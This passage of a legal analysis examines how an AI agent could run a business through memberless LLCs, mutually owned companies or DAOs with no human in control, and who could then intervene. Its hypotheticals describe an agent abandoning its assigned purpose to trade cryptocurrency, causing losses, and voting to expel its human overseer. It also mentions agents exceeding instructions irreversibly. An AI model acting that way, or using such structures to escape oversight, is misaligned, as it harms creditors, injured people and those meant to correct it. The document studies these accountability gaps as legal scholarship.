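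Unlike a company with no members, the pair is also vulnerable to a member's bankruptcy. If North went bankrupt, a human trustee would take over its property, which might include its rights over South. In *In re Albright* (2003), a bankruptcy court in Colorado allowed the trustee for an LLC's bankrupt sole member to take control of the company. Whether North's trustee could do the same depends on the state's rules about bankrupt members.

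### Why LoPucki fears them

Bayern sees "few systematic downsides" to memberless LLCs. He argues that software can already do almost anything a company can if one human agrees to act for it, so removing the human adds little to what the software can do.

LoPucki thinks the absence of a human controller matters a great deal. A person who fronts for an AI system can refuse to take part in something monstrous, and the police can threaten that person with prison. Friends and relatives can apply pressure too. If no human has control, a crime puts only the company's money at risk. Software can also copy itself into new companies within hours, in several countries at once, so closing one leaves the others running. A human fraudster who wants ten companies must recruit ten accomplices, or control all ten personally and so give investigators a link between them.

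He lists several reasons why someone might set up such a company, including terrorism, philanthropy, curiosity and a wish to escape liability. The last is the most relevant to ordinary businesses. If Maya told the agent only to make money, and it later committed fraud, a prosecutor might be unable to prove that she intended any crime. A victim could still sue her for carelessly releasing a dangerous system, because, as Bayern observed in 2014, the liability shield does not cover members' own wrongs. But the victim would have to find her, and she would need enough money to pay damages.

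LoPucki gives no example of a company without human controllers doing any of this, and his argument partly assumes that the software would be indifferent to human suffering unless programmed otherwise. His point about deterrence does not need that assumption, because even a well-meaning agent can make a mistake, and the usual way to make companies careful is to give somebody in charge a reason to fear the consequences.

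He is pessimistic about regulation because states and countries compete for the fees that companies pay to register. A company that disliked a new rule could move its registration elsewhere and keep operating in the same place. The draft Delaware bill for AI-run companies would ban memberless ones, but a founder who wanted a memberless company could choose another legal form or another state.

### Britain, Germany and Switzerland

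The 2017 study suggests that the American position is unusually loose. A British company must have at least one human director. A British limited liability partnership, which resembles an LLC, needs two members, but neither has to be human. If it has only one member for more than six months, that member can become personally liable for its debts. The study points out that if both members left at once, there would be nobody to hold liable, and no rule would close the partnership automatically. The partnership would probably not last, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and with no members to approve its accounts, it would miss its filings until the registrar struck it off. As far as the authors knew, no one had litigated these techniques.

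German lawyers have argued since 1915 about the *Keinmann-GmbH*, a limited company with no members. It can arise if a company inherits its only member's shares. Most German scholars accept that such a company can exist, but only for a transitional period before dissolving. One of their main objections is that it has no one to make decisions. The study suggests that software could remove that objection, though German law requires a company's directors to be human.

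A Swiss corporation cannot own all its own shares, directly or through a subsidiary, which rules out both of Bayern's methods. It also needs a human director. Software could make the decisions in practice, but a court might hold the director personally responsible for them. Daniel Häusermann, who co-wrote the study, developed the Swiss analysis further in a 2016 working paper.

The most promising Swiss form is the foundation, which has no members and can run a business without an owner. An autonomous system that served the public could probably operate inside one. A system that operated only for its own sake might not be able to, because a foundation needs someone to benefit. The authorities require a board of at least three people, and a government office permanently supervises most foundations.

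### Who could use the five powers?

If Maya's LLC had no members and the agent lost $600,000 on cryptocurrency, almost nobody inside the company could respond. The table compares her position under the uniform act with two alternatives, the cross-owned pair and Bayern's hypothetical company, whose 1,000 members can change nothing unless 990 of them agree.

| Power | No members | Two LLCs that own each other | 1,000 members, 990 votes needed |
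|---|---|---|---|
| Get information | Maya, but only about her time as a member | Each company, about the other | Any member |
| Sue the managers | Only the company itself | Each company, on the other's behalf | Any member, on the company's behalf |
| Remove the software | Nobody, unless the agreement names someone | Each company, by amending the other's agreement | 990 members acting together |
| Recover property | Only the company itself | Each company, on the other's behalf | Any member, on the company's behalf |
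| End the entity | No insider | Each company can dissolve the other | Any member can ask a court, on limited grounds |

Under the uniform act, only members can sue on the company's behalf, which is known as bringing a derivative claim. Maya gives up that right when she leaves, even if she keeps a right to some of the profits. The profit right does not entitle her to inspect new records either. In Delaware, a person who has acquired a member's economic interest can also bring a derivative claim, so a founder there could give that interest to someone with a reason to watch the company.

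In the cross-owned pair, every power has a holder, but the agent decides whether to use it. South has the right to sue over North's losses, but that right is useless if the software that caused the losses also controls South. A court would not see this problem from the membership records alone.

Bayern uses the 1,000 members to argue that owners are already dispensable. The founder would choose them largely at random, pay each a small sum to join, and pay twenty of them a little more to vote against every proposal, so that no proposal could reach 990 votes. The members would be "powerless figureheads", and the company would in practice be as free of human control as one with no members. He also suggests a simpler version, with four sympathetic members who must agree unanimously before interfering and who promise one another not to ask a court to dissolve the company.

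He is right that the 1,000 members would never vote to replace the agent. But some of a member's rights do not depend on winning a vote. Under the uniform act, an operating agreement cannot unreasonably restrict a member's right to information or to bring a derivative claim, and it cannot remove a court's power to dissolve the company at a member's request for fraud or oppression. One dissatisfied member could therefore demand the records, discover the cryptocurrency losses and go to court. A suspicious customer or journalist would need to persuade only one of the 1,000 members to do this.

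That member would have little money at stake and might not bother. Finding a defendant could also be difficult, because software owes no fiduciary duty and cannot be sued. But if the company had no appointed managers, the members themselves would by default owe duties of loyalty and care under the uniform act. A member who had taken money to block every proposal, including one to stop the losses, might be liable for doing so. In a company with no members, nobody could be held liable on that basis.

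The comparison works better in Delaware, where founders can remove more of these rights. In *R & R Capital v Buck & Doe Run Valley Farms* (2008), the state's Court of Chancery held that LLC members could waive their right to seek dissolution. A Delaware agreement can also restrict access to records. A founder who used all these freedoms could leave the members with very few rights, which supports Bayern's claim that having weak members differs only in degree from having none.

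A founder could also use the same flexibility to restore human oversight. Maya's agreement could give Oscar, the retired accountant, access to the bank account and the agent's logs, and the power to suspend the agent. It could also require his approval for any amendment, so the agent could not remove him without his consent. But no LLC statute would require Maya to appoint him or to arrange for a successor after his death. Cayman's STAR law, by contrast, requires a willing enforcer.

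## Whom do DAO statutes make answerable?

Instead of an ordinary LLC, Maya could register a DAO and put her translation agent in charge of it. Laws in several American states make a registered DAO a legal person. The DAO must meet outsiders' claims from its own assets, and its token holders are supposed to oversee it. But token holders usually owe no fiduciary duty and can ignore what the DAO does. In Wyoming, though not in Utah or Tennessee, any interested party can ask a court to dissolve a DAO company that no human controls.

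A DAO runs on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that act automatically, for example by paying a grant once enough votes support it. To vote, a token holder signs with a private key, a secret code that controls the account holding the tokens. The blockchain checks the key but not who is using it, so an AI agent with the key can vote as easily as a person. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 academic papers on blockchains and AI agents. It reports that agents have begun to trade and take part in governance, but that nobody has worked out a common security framework for agents in that role.

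### Who answers for an unregistered DAO?

A DAO can end up in court even if it has not registered anywhere. In three cases, federal judges in California have had to decide who is answerable for such a DAO.

In *CFTC v Ooki DAO* (2022–23), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued a DAO that ran a platform for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. The founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, had handed control from their company to token holders in 2021. The CFTC alleged that the platform was trading without the required registration and did not check customers' identities. The CFTC treated the DAO as an unincorporated association made up of the token holders who had voted.

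The DAO had no office or registered agent, so the CFTC served the lawsuit through the help chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. The judge accepted this because the DAO evidently knew about the case, but he also told the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner, as token holders it could identify. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the court entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542, a trading ban and an order to take down the website. The CFTC did not ask the court to make individual voters pay.

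*Sarcuni v bZx DAO* (2023) involved the same project under an earlier name. A hacker tricked one of its developers and stole about $55 million in cryptocurrency. Users who lost money sued the DAO, its founders and several companies for negligence. They argued that the DAO was a general partnership, a business whose co-owners are each personally liable for all its debts. The judge let the negligence claim proceed, finding the partnership argument plausible because token holders could govern the project and share in its profits.

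In *Samuels v Lido DAO* (2024), Andrew Samuels had lost money on tokens in Lido, a service for earning returns on cryptocurrency. He sued the DAO and four investment firms for selling unregistered securities, again on the theory that the DAO was a partnership. The judge let the claim proceed against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly because Samuels alleged that they had taken an active part in running Lido. The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged this about it.

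In *Sarcuni* and *Samuels*, the courts decided only that the claims could go ahead, not that any token holder had to pay. Even so, the rulings give people with voting tokens a strong reason to care what a DAO does. The claimants in both cases could also pursue identifiable people and companies, and in *Ooki* the CFTC could at least pursue the founders.

The partnership theory would not work if software cast all the votes, because a partnership needs at least two legal persons and an AI agent is not one. If Maya were the only human behind an unregistered DAO, a court would probably treat the business as hers and make her pay its debts. If she had disappeared, a claimant might win by default, as the CFTC did, but would then have to find assets to seize.

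Registering a DAO protects its members from most of this personal liability, as does using a foundation company like ENS's. This protection removes one of the token holders' main reasons to monitor the DAO.

### Wyoming's change of mind

Wyoming's first law for DAO companies, the *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement*, took effect in July 2021. It let a founder choose an "algorithmically managed" LLC, managed by a smart contract instead of its members. The company still needed at least one member, and its smart contracts had to be updatable. If the code conflicted with the articles of organization, the code generally prevailed.

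The state reversed part of this within a year, when Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) abolished the algorithmically managed type. Under the current rule, in Wyoming Statutes' *Management*, the members manage the DAO, either alone or together with the smart contracts. Every smart contract must be changeable, but the rule doesn't require that a human be able to change it, so an agent could hold the only key that permits an update.

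The 2022 act also added two grounds for dissolution. A DAO company must dissolve if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person", or if all its members have withdrawn. Under Wyoming Statutes' *Events causing dissolution*, an ordinary LLC can go 90 days without a member, but the DAO law gives no such grace period. Bayern's method of leaving an LLC with no members therefore fails at once if the LLC has registered as a DAO.

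An older ground for dissolution covers a DAO that has "failed to approve any proposals or take any actions" for a year. This suits a project that its members have abandoned, but it would not apply to Maya's agent, which could go on translating manuals for years after the last human stopped monitoring it.

Any interested party can ask a court to dissolve the company, and the court must do so if it finds one of the grounds. According to a staff comment in Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022), a working draft of the bill, this route was meant for cases where the usual processes had failed, such as when no human remained in control. The draft would have sent petitioners to the secretary of state, who would have had 90 days to investigate and respond. The legislature instead chose the staff's alternative wording, which sends them to court. An outsider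 must therefore pay for a lawsuit and gather evidence that an official might have collected.

The act defines neither "control" nor "interested party". An unpaid supplier would have a good argument for being an interested party, but a worried neighbour would have a weaker one. It is harder to say who has control. Suppose Maya kept a key that could replace the agent but had not used it for six years. She would probably still have control because she could intervene, but in practice nobody would be supervising the agent.

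A founder can also avoid the test, because it applies only to companies that register as DAOs. Maya could instead register an ordinary Wyoming LLC whose operating agreement puts the agent in charge. She would then be subject to the 90-day rule, but not to any requirement of human control.

### What the laws require

Tennessee's 2022 law closely follows Wyoming's original version. Utah's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act*, in force since January 2024, creates a separate legal form called a limited liability decentralized autonomous organization. Later in 2024, the *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* gave Wyoming a second form, for nonprofit groups.

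| | Wyoming DAO LLC | Wyoming nonprofit association | Utah | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum membership | One | 100 | One, but several persons must share the decisions | One |
| Required contact | Registered agent | None; naming an agent for lawsuits is optional | Registered agent, plus a human organiser and a human legal representative | Registered agent |
| Members' fiduciary duties, by default | None, only good faith | None, only good faith | None | None, only good faith |
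| Information | Members cannot demand records that are already on an open blockchain | Members can demand records relevant to their rights, unless these are on a blockchain they can read | Anyone can read the code and monitor the smart contracts' transactions | As for a Wyoming DAO LLC |
| Main grounds for dissolution | Majority vote; a year of inaction; no lawful purpose; no human in control; no members | Members' vote; court order; too few members | None of its own; ordinary LLC rules apply | Majority vote, if members manage it; a year of inaction; state order if it has no lawful purpose |

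A registered agent accepts legal papers and has no duty to supervise the organisation. Utah's legal representative does more, handling tasks that cannot be done on a blockchain, such as signing a paper contract. But the representative has only the authority the by-laws give, is not personally liable for acts on the DAO's behalf, and owes no fiduciary duty merely because of the role. The representative could tell a creditor whom to contact, but has no duty to object if the AI agent ruins the business.

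Utah requires the most disclosure. A DAO there must have a public interface where anyone can monitor its smart contracts and find out how to contact its administrator, if it has one. The public could then see a loss of cryptocurrency held in those contracts, but not a transfer from an ordinary bank account. The other three laws excuse an organisation from supplying information that members can find on a blockchain. This assumes that members can and will read blockchain records. Members also cannot tell from a list of payments why the agent made them.

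The voting rules rest on the same assumption. A majority can dissolve the organisation or replace its managers, but only if enough token holders vote, and few did in ENS's restructuring vote. Token holders can have good reasons not to take part, because each owns a small share and anyone who spends weeks investigating a suspicious payment does so mostly for other people's benefit. Members owe no fiduciary duty by default, so a member who ignores a theft has ordinarily broken no legal duty.

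Tennessee gives members less power if they choose management by software. Tennessee Code's *Management* (2022) still allows a smart contract to be the manager, but Tennessee Code's *Dissolution* lets members dissolve the company by majority vote only if it is "member-managed". Members of a software-managed company would need another ground to dissolve it. Wyoming had the same restriction in its 2021 law but removed it in the 2022 act.

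Utah makes some DAO members answerable to outsiders. If a DAO refuses to comply with a judgment, the members who voted against complying can be liable for payment in proportion to their voting rights. A member with 10% of the votes could owe $20,000 of a $200,000 judgment. This discourages token holders from using their votes to cheat a creditor, but a member who abstains owes nothing.

Under the same law, if an error or an attack disables a DAO or fundamentally changes how it works, the members keep their protection, but the person who deployed or upgraded it may be liable for bad faith or gross negligence. Maya could therefore face a claim if she released an agent she knew was likely to misbehave. A claimant would first have to show that the agent's conduct counted as an error in the DAO's "software code", which is not obvious if the code worked as designed and the agent made a bad decision.

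### One hundred members

Wyoming's nonprofit form has the highest membership requirement, at 100 members. They must join by mutual consent for a common nonprofit purpose. The association can run a profitable business, but it must use the profits for that purpose and cannot pay dividends. Maya could use this form to provide free translations for refugees, funded by paying customers.

The act's 100-member minimum does not guarantee 100 potential human critics, because the act defines a "person" to include corporations and other commercial entities. The association also need not keep a list of members, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that it has fewer than 100. If membership falls below 100, the association normally becomes an ordinary unincorporated nonprofit association, which needs only two members under the *Wyoming Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act*.

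The association needs no administrator, the act's term for someone the members authorise to carry out tasks. If it has neither an administrator nor an agent to receive lawsuit papers, a claimant can serve them on any member, who does not become liable just by receiving them. The association's rules can make its software permanently unchangeable, which Wyoming forbids for a DAO company. A court can order dissolution, but the act does not specify who may ask for it or on what grounds.

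The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), effective 1 July 2026, revises this law without changing any of that. Most of its amendments tidy up the wording, and none requires a human to be in control. One clarifies that an administrator need not be a member, which would let an association appoint an independent professional.

### Virginia and the Marshall Islands

Other legislatures have followed, but they differ on who should be on record. The Virginia General Assembly's *Limited Liability Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act* (2026), a draft before a House of Delegates committee in February 2026, would let either token holders or smart contracts manage a DAO. It would give token holders better information than existing laws do by requiring the DAO to keep records of votes, token holdings and asset sales that they and the registered agent could inspect. The DAO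 would also have to send the state an annual report of its proposals and votes.

The draft copies Utah's rule making members liable if they vote against paying a judgment, but it caps their liability at what they have already contributed on the blockchain, which makes the rule a much weaker deterrent. The draft also contradicts itself, because one section puts the smart contracts above the operating agreement and the next does the reverse. If a DAO's agent followed the code, a judge would have to resolve that conflict before deciding whether the agent had broken the rules.

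The Marshall Islands passed its Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act in 2022. Following Wyoming's original statute, the act lets a DAO choose to be managed by its members or by an algorithm. It also requires an identity check on anyone who holds a large share of the voting rights, a threshold that later amendments set at 25%. The authorities can therefore learn who is behind a large block of tokens, but being identified does not give that person a duty to monitor the software.

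### If one AI agent controls every token

Suppose Maya's DAO has issued a million voting tokens, all in one account, and only the agent has the private key. The agent votes to switch from translating to trading cryptocurrency, and loses $600,000. Whether anyone can object depends partly on who owns the tokens.

The agent cannot own the tokens. If Maya never transferred them to anyone else, they are probably still hers, and giving the agent the key does not change that. She would then be the DAO's only member. She could go to court as a member, but she could not vote, because the smart contract would reject any vote made without the key. A judge could order her or the company hosting the agent to shut the agent down. But if nobody had a copy of the key, nobody could carry out a court order to move the tokens.

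Maya could instead leave the business without a human owner by transferring the tokens to North, one of the two LLCs that own each other, and letting the agent run both LLCs. North can be a member, but only someone outside the arrangement could then object.

An unpaid supplier of a Wyoming DAO company could petition for its dissolution on the ground that no human was in control. The public blockchain would show that one account held every vote, but not that software held its key, so the supplier would need evidence from bank records, server accounts or witnesses. If the petition succeeded, the court would have to dissolve the company. The act does not let the court replace the agent instead. If Maya still owned the tokens and could regain control of them, the petition might fail, but she could then object herself.

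North alone could not form a Wyoming nonprofit association. The agent would need 99 more members, and other companies it ran might satisfy the act's wording. A court might find that a hundred companies run by one agent had not joined by "mutual consent", but somebody would have to bring the case, and the act gives no outsider a clear right to do so.

Maya should not be able to register this arrangement as a Utah DAO, because she must submit evidence that several persons share the decisions. But the agent could acquire all the tokens later, and Utah's act does not provide for dissolution if that happens. A creditor might argue, though the argument is untested, that the DAO had lost its separate legal personality, which the act grants to an organisation that "meets the requirements of this act". If the agent voted against paying a judgment, North would be liable for the whole sum but might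 have no money.

The agent could avoid challenge most easily by running a Tennessee DAO company. Tennessee does not require human control, and trading cryptocurrency is a lawful purpose, so the secretary of state would have no reason to dissolve the company. The supplier could sue for the unpaid bill but could not challenge the change of business.

In a Marshall Islands DAO, North would hold far more than 25% of the votes, so the identity check should either find a human behind North or show that there is none. If there is none, an official might refuse the registration. If Maya had put a friend's name on the form, the authorities could question the friend, who might know nothing about the trades.

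Maya could improve accountability under all five laws by giving a single token to Oscar, the retired accountant. He could never outvote the agent, but as a member he would have some right to information and a better claim to be heard in court. In Wyoming, for instance, a member of an LLC can ask a judge to dissolve the company if it can no longer reasonably carry on its business in line with its articles. Maya would need to write the trading limit into the smart contract as well as the articles, because the code prevails if the two conflict.

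She would also have to protect Oscar's membership. Under the default rules for a Wyoming nonprofit association, a majority of the votes cast can expel a member, so the agent could vote him out if he asked difficult questions.

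## Who outside the entity can act when no one inside can?

If the agent expels Oscar, or Maya never gives him a token, only outsiders can hold her business to account. An attorney general can enforce a charitable purpose but usually not a private one. Creditors and injured people can claim money, and if the entity cannot pay, they can sometimes persuade a court to put someone else in charge of it. Banks and registered agents can stop serving an entity, but they have no duty to check that it pursues its purpose.

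### The attorney general and charitable purposes

A US state attorney general can sue on a charity's behalf without having personally lost anything. Drawing on their experience as state and federal charity officials, Atkins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Charitable Oversight* that often nobody else can pursue a trustee who steals a scholarship fund. They add that a nonprofit's board members own no part of it, so they have no financial reason to watch it closely. If Maya had founded a free tutoring charity and its agent had lost the endowment on cryptocurrency, the attorney general could demand the records and sue the directors who let it happen.

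Attorneys general can also influence a decision before it takes effect. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California had negotiated conditions. One condition was that the nonprofit would keep the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors.

This power usually covers only charities because the attorney general represents the public, which has no particular interest in a private purpose. American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of the law by leading judges, lawyers and scholars. According to a court order reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, the Restatement treats a purpose as charitable if achieving it would benefit the community enough. The Restatement sets no fixed standard because a community's interests change. An agent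 that did medical research and published the results for free would probably pass, but Maya's translation business would not, because it serves paying customers.

Founders choose the entity's purpose, so a founder who wanted to avoid the attorney general could choose a commercial one. Bermuda is unusual in letting its attorney general enforce a private purpose trust as a last resort.

Even a charity may never attract an official's attention. Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, surveyed the state and territorial offices that oversee American charities in 2013 and 2014. The 48 jurisdictions that reported had about 355 staff in total, including support staff. Charity oversight occupied less than one full-time employee in 31% of jurisdictions, and ten or more in only 19%.

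Those figures are old, but Atkins and colleagues wrote in 2025 that state resources had stayed largely the same while the number of charities grew. More than 300,000 new charities gained tax-exempt status between 2020 and 2023. Atkins and colleagues are officials with an interest in larger budgets, but they also cite outside evidence that federal oversight is limited. The IRS examines less than 1% of tax-exempt organisations each year. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, studied organisations that had used a short application form between 2015 and 2019 and found that 26% to 46% of them did not qualify for the status they had received. An AI-run charity could probably register without anyone asking who made its decisions.

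Charity offices also spend much of their effort regulating fundraising. Lott and colleagues found that fundraising abuses were the most common subject of enforcement, at 62%, compared with 36% each for trust enforcement and governance. In 23 states, the attorney general shares the regulation of fundraising with another office, usually the secretary of state's, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's handbook chapter *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (2021). A tutoring charity funded entirely by Maya's original gift would never ask the public for money, so few people would have a reason to complain about it.

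### Can a donor sue? Musk v OpenAI

Donors might fill some of these gaps if courts let them. The common law usually stops them from suing over a completed gift, but in January 2026 a federal judge in California took a more generous view of donors' right to sue in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He argued that he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and its technology would be open source. OpenAI replied that a donor lacked the "special interest" needed to enforce a charitable trust. It also argued that Musk had given up any interest he once had, because the money had passed through intermediaries. Most of these were donor-advised funds. Once a donor pays into such a fund, the fund owns the money and the donor can only recommend which charities should receive it.

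Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments. California's supreme court decided in 1964 that the attorney general is not the only person who can enforce a charitable trust, partly because it is hard for one official to do the whole job. In 2005, a California appeals court let a donor sue over the terms of a university professorship the donor had funded. The Restatement (Third), published in 2012, expressly includes the settlor among those who may sue. Gonzalez Rogers also noted that the intermediaries had passed the money on as Musk advised, and that he was suing the charity that received it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes her concern that a contrary ruling would weaken enforcement of "a large swath of charitable trusts".

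Musk still lost on 18 May, when the jury found after two hours of deliberation that he had sued too late and the judge agreed, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that Musk would appeal to a federal appeals court. The ruling on standing is therefore one trial judge's interpretation of California law, which other judges may follow or reject.

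The time limit for suing is a particular problem for outsiders, because it can start running when they should have discovered a breach, even if they did not. For example, Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024, and his fraud claim had a three-year limit, so it would be late if he should have known the facts before August 2021. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in 2019, but Musk argued that the announcements did not reveal how much staff and intellectual property had moved there. Some of his best evidence came from the private notes of co-founder Greg Brockman, which he obtained only through the lawsuit. An ordinary donor to an AI-run charity would probably know much less than Musk, who was a founder and major donor and still had to sue to see such records.

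If Maya had given her money to a tutoring charity in California, she could cite the ruling when she asked a court to stop the agent from trading cryptocurrency. The ruling would not help her with the translation company, because the judge was deciding who can enforce a charitable trust.

### Asking a court to end the company

The state can end a company even if the company has no charitable purpose. In Delaware, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers, or to cancel an LLC's certificate of formation for abuse or misuse. In Britain, the business secretary can petition to wind up a company in the public interest.

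The Delaware power would apply to Maya's LLC if the agent used it to defraud customers. It would probably not help if the agent stopped translating and lawfully traded cryptocurrency instead. That would breach the company's own terms but give the public no obvious reason to complain.

Judges are reluctant to dissolve an entity even when its managers have behaved badly. In 2020, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked a court to dissolve the National Rifle Association, alleging that its executives had spent its money on themselves. In 2022, the judge dismissed that part of the case. He called dissolution the "corporate death penalty" and held that James had not alleged the kind of public harm that could justify it. She continued her case against the executives, and in 2024 a jury found that the association's former leader, Wayne LaPierre, owed it about $4.4 million. If an AI managed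 the entity, an attorney general could not bring that kind of case against its managers unless a human director or officer had also broken a duty.

A court can sometimes order a change less drastic than dissolution. In 1892, the Ohio Supreme Court held that Standard Oil of Ohio had wrongly let the trustees of the Standard Oil Trust control it. The court ordered the company to give up the arrangement but did not dissolve the company. An attorney general could cite this decision when asking a judge to restore human control of a company. The argument would be hard to win against an LLC, because modern LLC laws let members delegate far more than nineteenth-century corporations could.

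Officials can also dissolve a company without a trial if it fails to file a required report or pay a fee. This removes many abandoned businesses from the register, but an agent that files every form on time could keep an ownerless company in good standing for decades.

An attorney general can also sue a company for breaking the law without trying to dissolve it. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its AI agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The state can bring such a case regardless of the defendant's purpose or who owns it.

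### What an unpaid creditor can claim

Suppose Maya's LLC owes $40,000 to a company that rents it servers. The company's claim is against the LLC, which made the contract through the agent. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 does not let a party escape a contract just because software made it, as long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". An LLC that has authorised an agent to rent servers should find it hard to deny that the rental was its own act.

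If the creditor wins, it can ask the court to take money from the LLC's bank account or order the sale of its equipment. It can also require the LLC to answer questions about where its assets are, but it cannot require the agent to go back to translating.

If a trustee runs the business directly, without a company, the trustee makes the contracts and is ordinarily personally liable on them, with a right to be reimbursed from the trust fund. Unless the contract limits this liability, the trustee has a strong reason to check what the agent is ordering.

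Creditors generally cannot sue on an LLC's behalf when the people running it mismanage it. In *CML V v Bax* (2011), a lender accused the managers of an insolvent Delaware LLC of mismanaging it and selling assets to insiders. The state's supreme court held that the lender could not sue them on the company's behalf because the LLC act does not give creditors that right. Creditors of an insolvent Delaware corporation can bring these claims, and the state's draft bill for AI-run companies would give those companies' creditors standing too. In a memberless LLC, the rule in *Bax* could leave nobody able to bring the claim until someone took over the company.

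The court reasoned that lenders can protect themselves by contract. A bank lending Maya's LLC $1 million could insist on audited accounts, a human guarantor and the right to seize the translation software. The server company could demand payment in advance. But people the agent injures have no contract through which to demand such protections.

### What an injured person can claim

Suppose the agent translates the manual for a pressure cooker and leaves out a safety warning. Lena follows the translation and suffers serious burns. Like the server company, she can sue the LLC, and *Moffatt* suggests that it could not blame its software.

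According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot suggested to Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively. The Canadian law firm Lerners summarises the decision as finding that the airline owed him a duty of care and negligently gave him misleading information through the chatbot, and that he lost money by relying on it.

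This was a small claim worth about 800 Canadian dollars, and the decision does not bind other courts. Only the airline had to pay. If every human had left Air Canada before the chatbot answered, Moffatt would have had the same claim against the airline and no new claim against anyone else.

Lena may therefore want to sue Maya as well, for carelessly releasing the agent. A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents Maya from arguing in her defence that the agent caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The bill's author described it as a "simple but powerful guardrail", according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

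AB 316 would apply to Maya even if she had left years earlier, because she developed the agent. It would also apply to the LLC, which used the agent. Harbour might count as a user too if it supplied a director to carry out the agent's decisions. Oscar probably would not if he had only watched.

But the law removes a defence without creating a new claim. The California Legislature's official bill analysis, *AB 316*, describes it alongside the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Lena would still need to prove that Maya was careless and that this caused the burns. Maya could argue that she could not have foreseen the injury, or that someone else, such as the developer of the underlying AI model, was more to blame.

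### Could the founder have foreseen it?

Foreseeability is likely to be the hardest issue in a case against a founder who has left. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that an AI system's autonomy can shield everyone around it. They imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user's instruction was lawful and general, so it is hard to show that the user intended or foresaw the copying. AB 316 would stop the user from using the AI's autonomy as a defence, but the user could still argue that the copying was unforeseeable.

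Blycha and colleagues are more optimistic about claimants' chances. They argue that a defendant needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. In published incidents, agents have sometimes exceeded their instructions and done things that cannot be undone. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is a foreseeable risk, which a responsible person should limit before releasing the agent.

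Lena's claim is fairly strong under either approach. Mistranslating a safety warning is an obvious danger for a business that translates manuals, and Maya should have tested for it. A claim would be weaker if the agent had broken into another company's computers six years after she left, following several changes of model. A judge might accept that some agents do such things but still doubt that Maya's earlier carelessness caused the break-in.

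Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a court look for evidence of human fault by examining the goals the system pursued, the consequences it could predict and its safeguards, then tracing these features back to the people who chose them. If Maya had rewarded the agent only for speed and given it no way to check warnings, those choices would count against her. The method depends on records surviving after she has left.

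Lena might also sue the company that supplied the AI model. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which supplied software for screening job applicants, because it could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz sees the case as a sign that AI suppliers may be directly liable for what their systems do. It expects suppliers to pass responsibility to their customers by contract, but notes that these contracts do not bind consumers. A customer's promise to cover the supplier's losses is also worthless if the customer is a company with no assets. Suppliers therefore have a reason to find out who is behind an account before they let an agent run on it.

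### When the entity has nothing to take

A judgment gives Lena the right to collect money from the LLC's assets, but the LLC may have very few. A translation business can rent its servers, license its AI model and own no office. The agent could also pass each month's revenue to another company it runs, so the LLC never held more than a few hundred dollars.

Owners used similar methods long before AI. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi hit a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies that Carlton allegedly controlled, each with two taxis and only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. The state's highest court held that these facts were not enough to make Carlton pay personally, but it let the pedestrian amend his claim to argue that Carlton had been running the business for himself. Lena could not make that argument about a memberless LLC, because it has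 no owner.

Mukherjee and Chang describe how Roman law approached the problem. A slave could run a business with a fund called a *peculium* but could not be sued, so a creditor could sue the slave's master instead. The master was normally liable only up to the value of the fund, much as liability is limited in a modern company, but he owed the full amount if he had ordered the transaction. Lena may not have anyone like the master to sue, as a Roman creditor always did.

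If the agent has moved money out of the LLC, a creditor can ask a court to reverse the transfer. American states generally allow this if the LLC moved the money to cheat creditors, or if it was insolvent and received less than fair value in return. This works best when an identifiable person or company received the money, and may achieve nothing if the assets are now cryptocurrency that nobody has the key to.

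### Receivers and bankruptcy trustees

Lena and the server company may do better by asking a court to replace the agent. A receiver is a person a court appoints to take control of property, for example when managers are hiding or wasting it. A trustee in bankruptcy does a similar job for an insolvent debtor, under rules that protect all its creditors.

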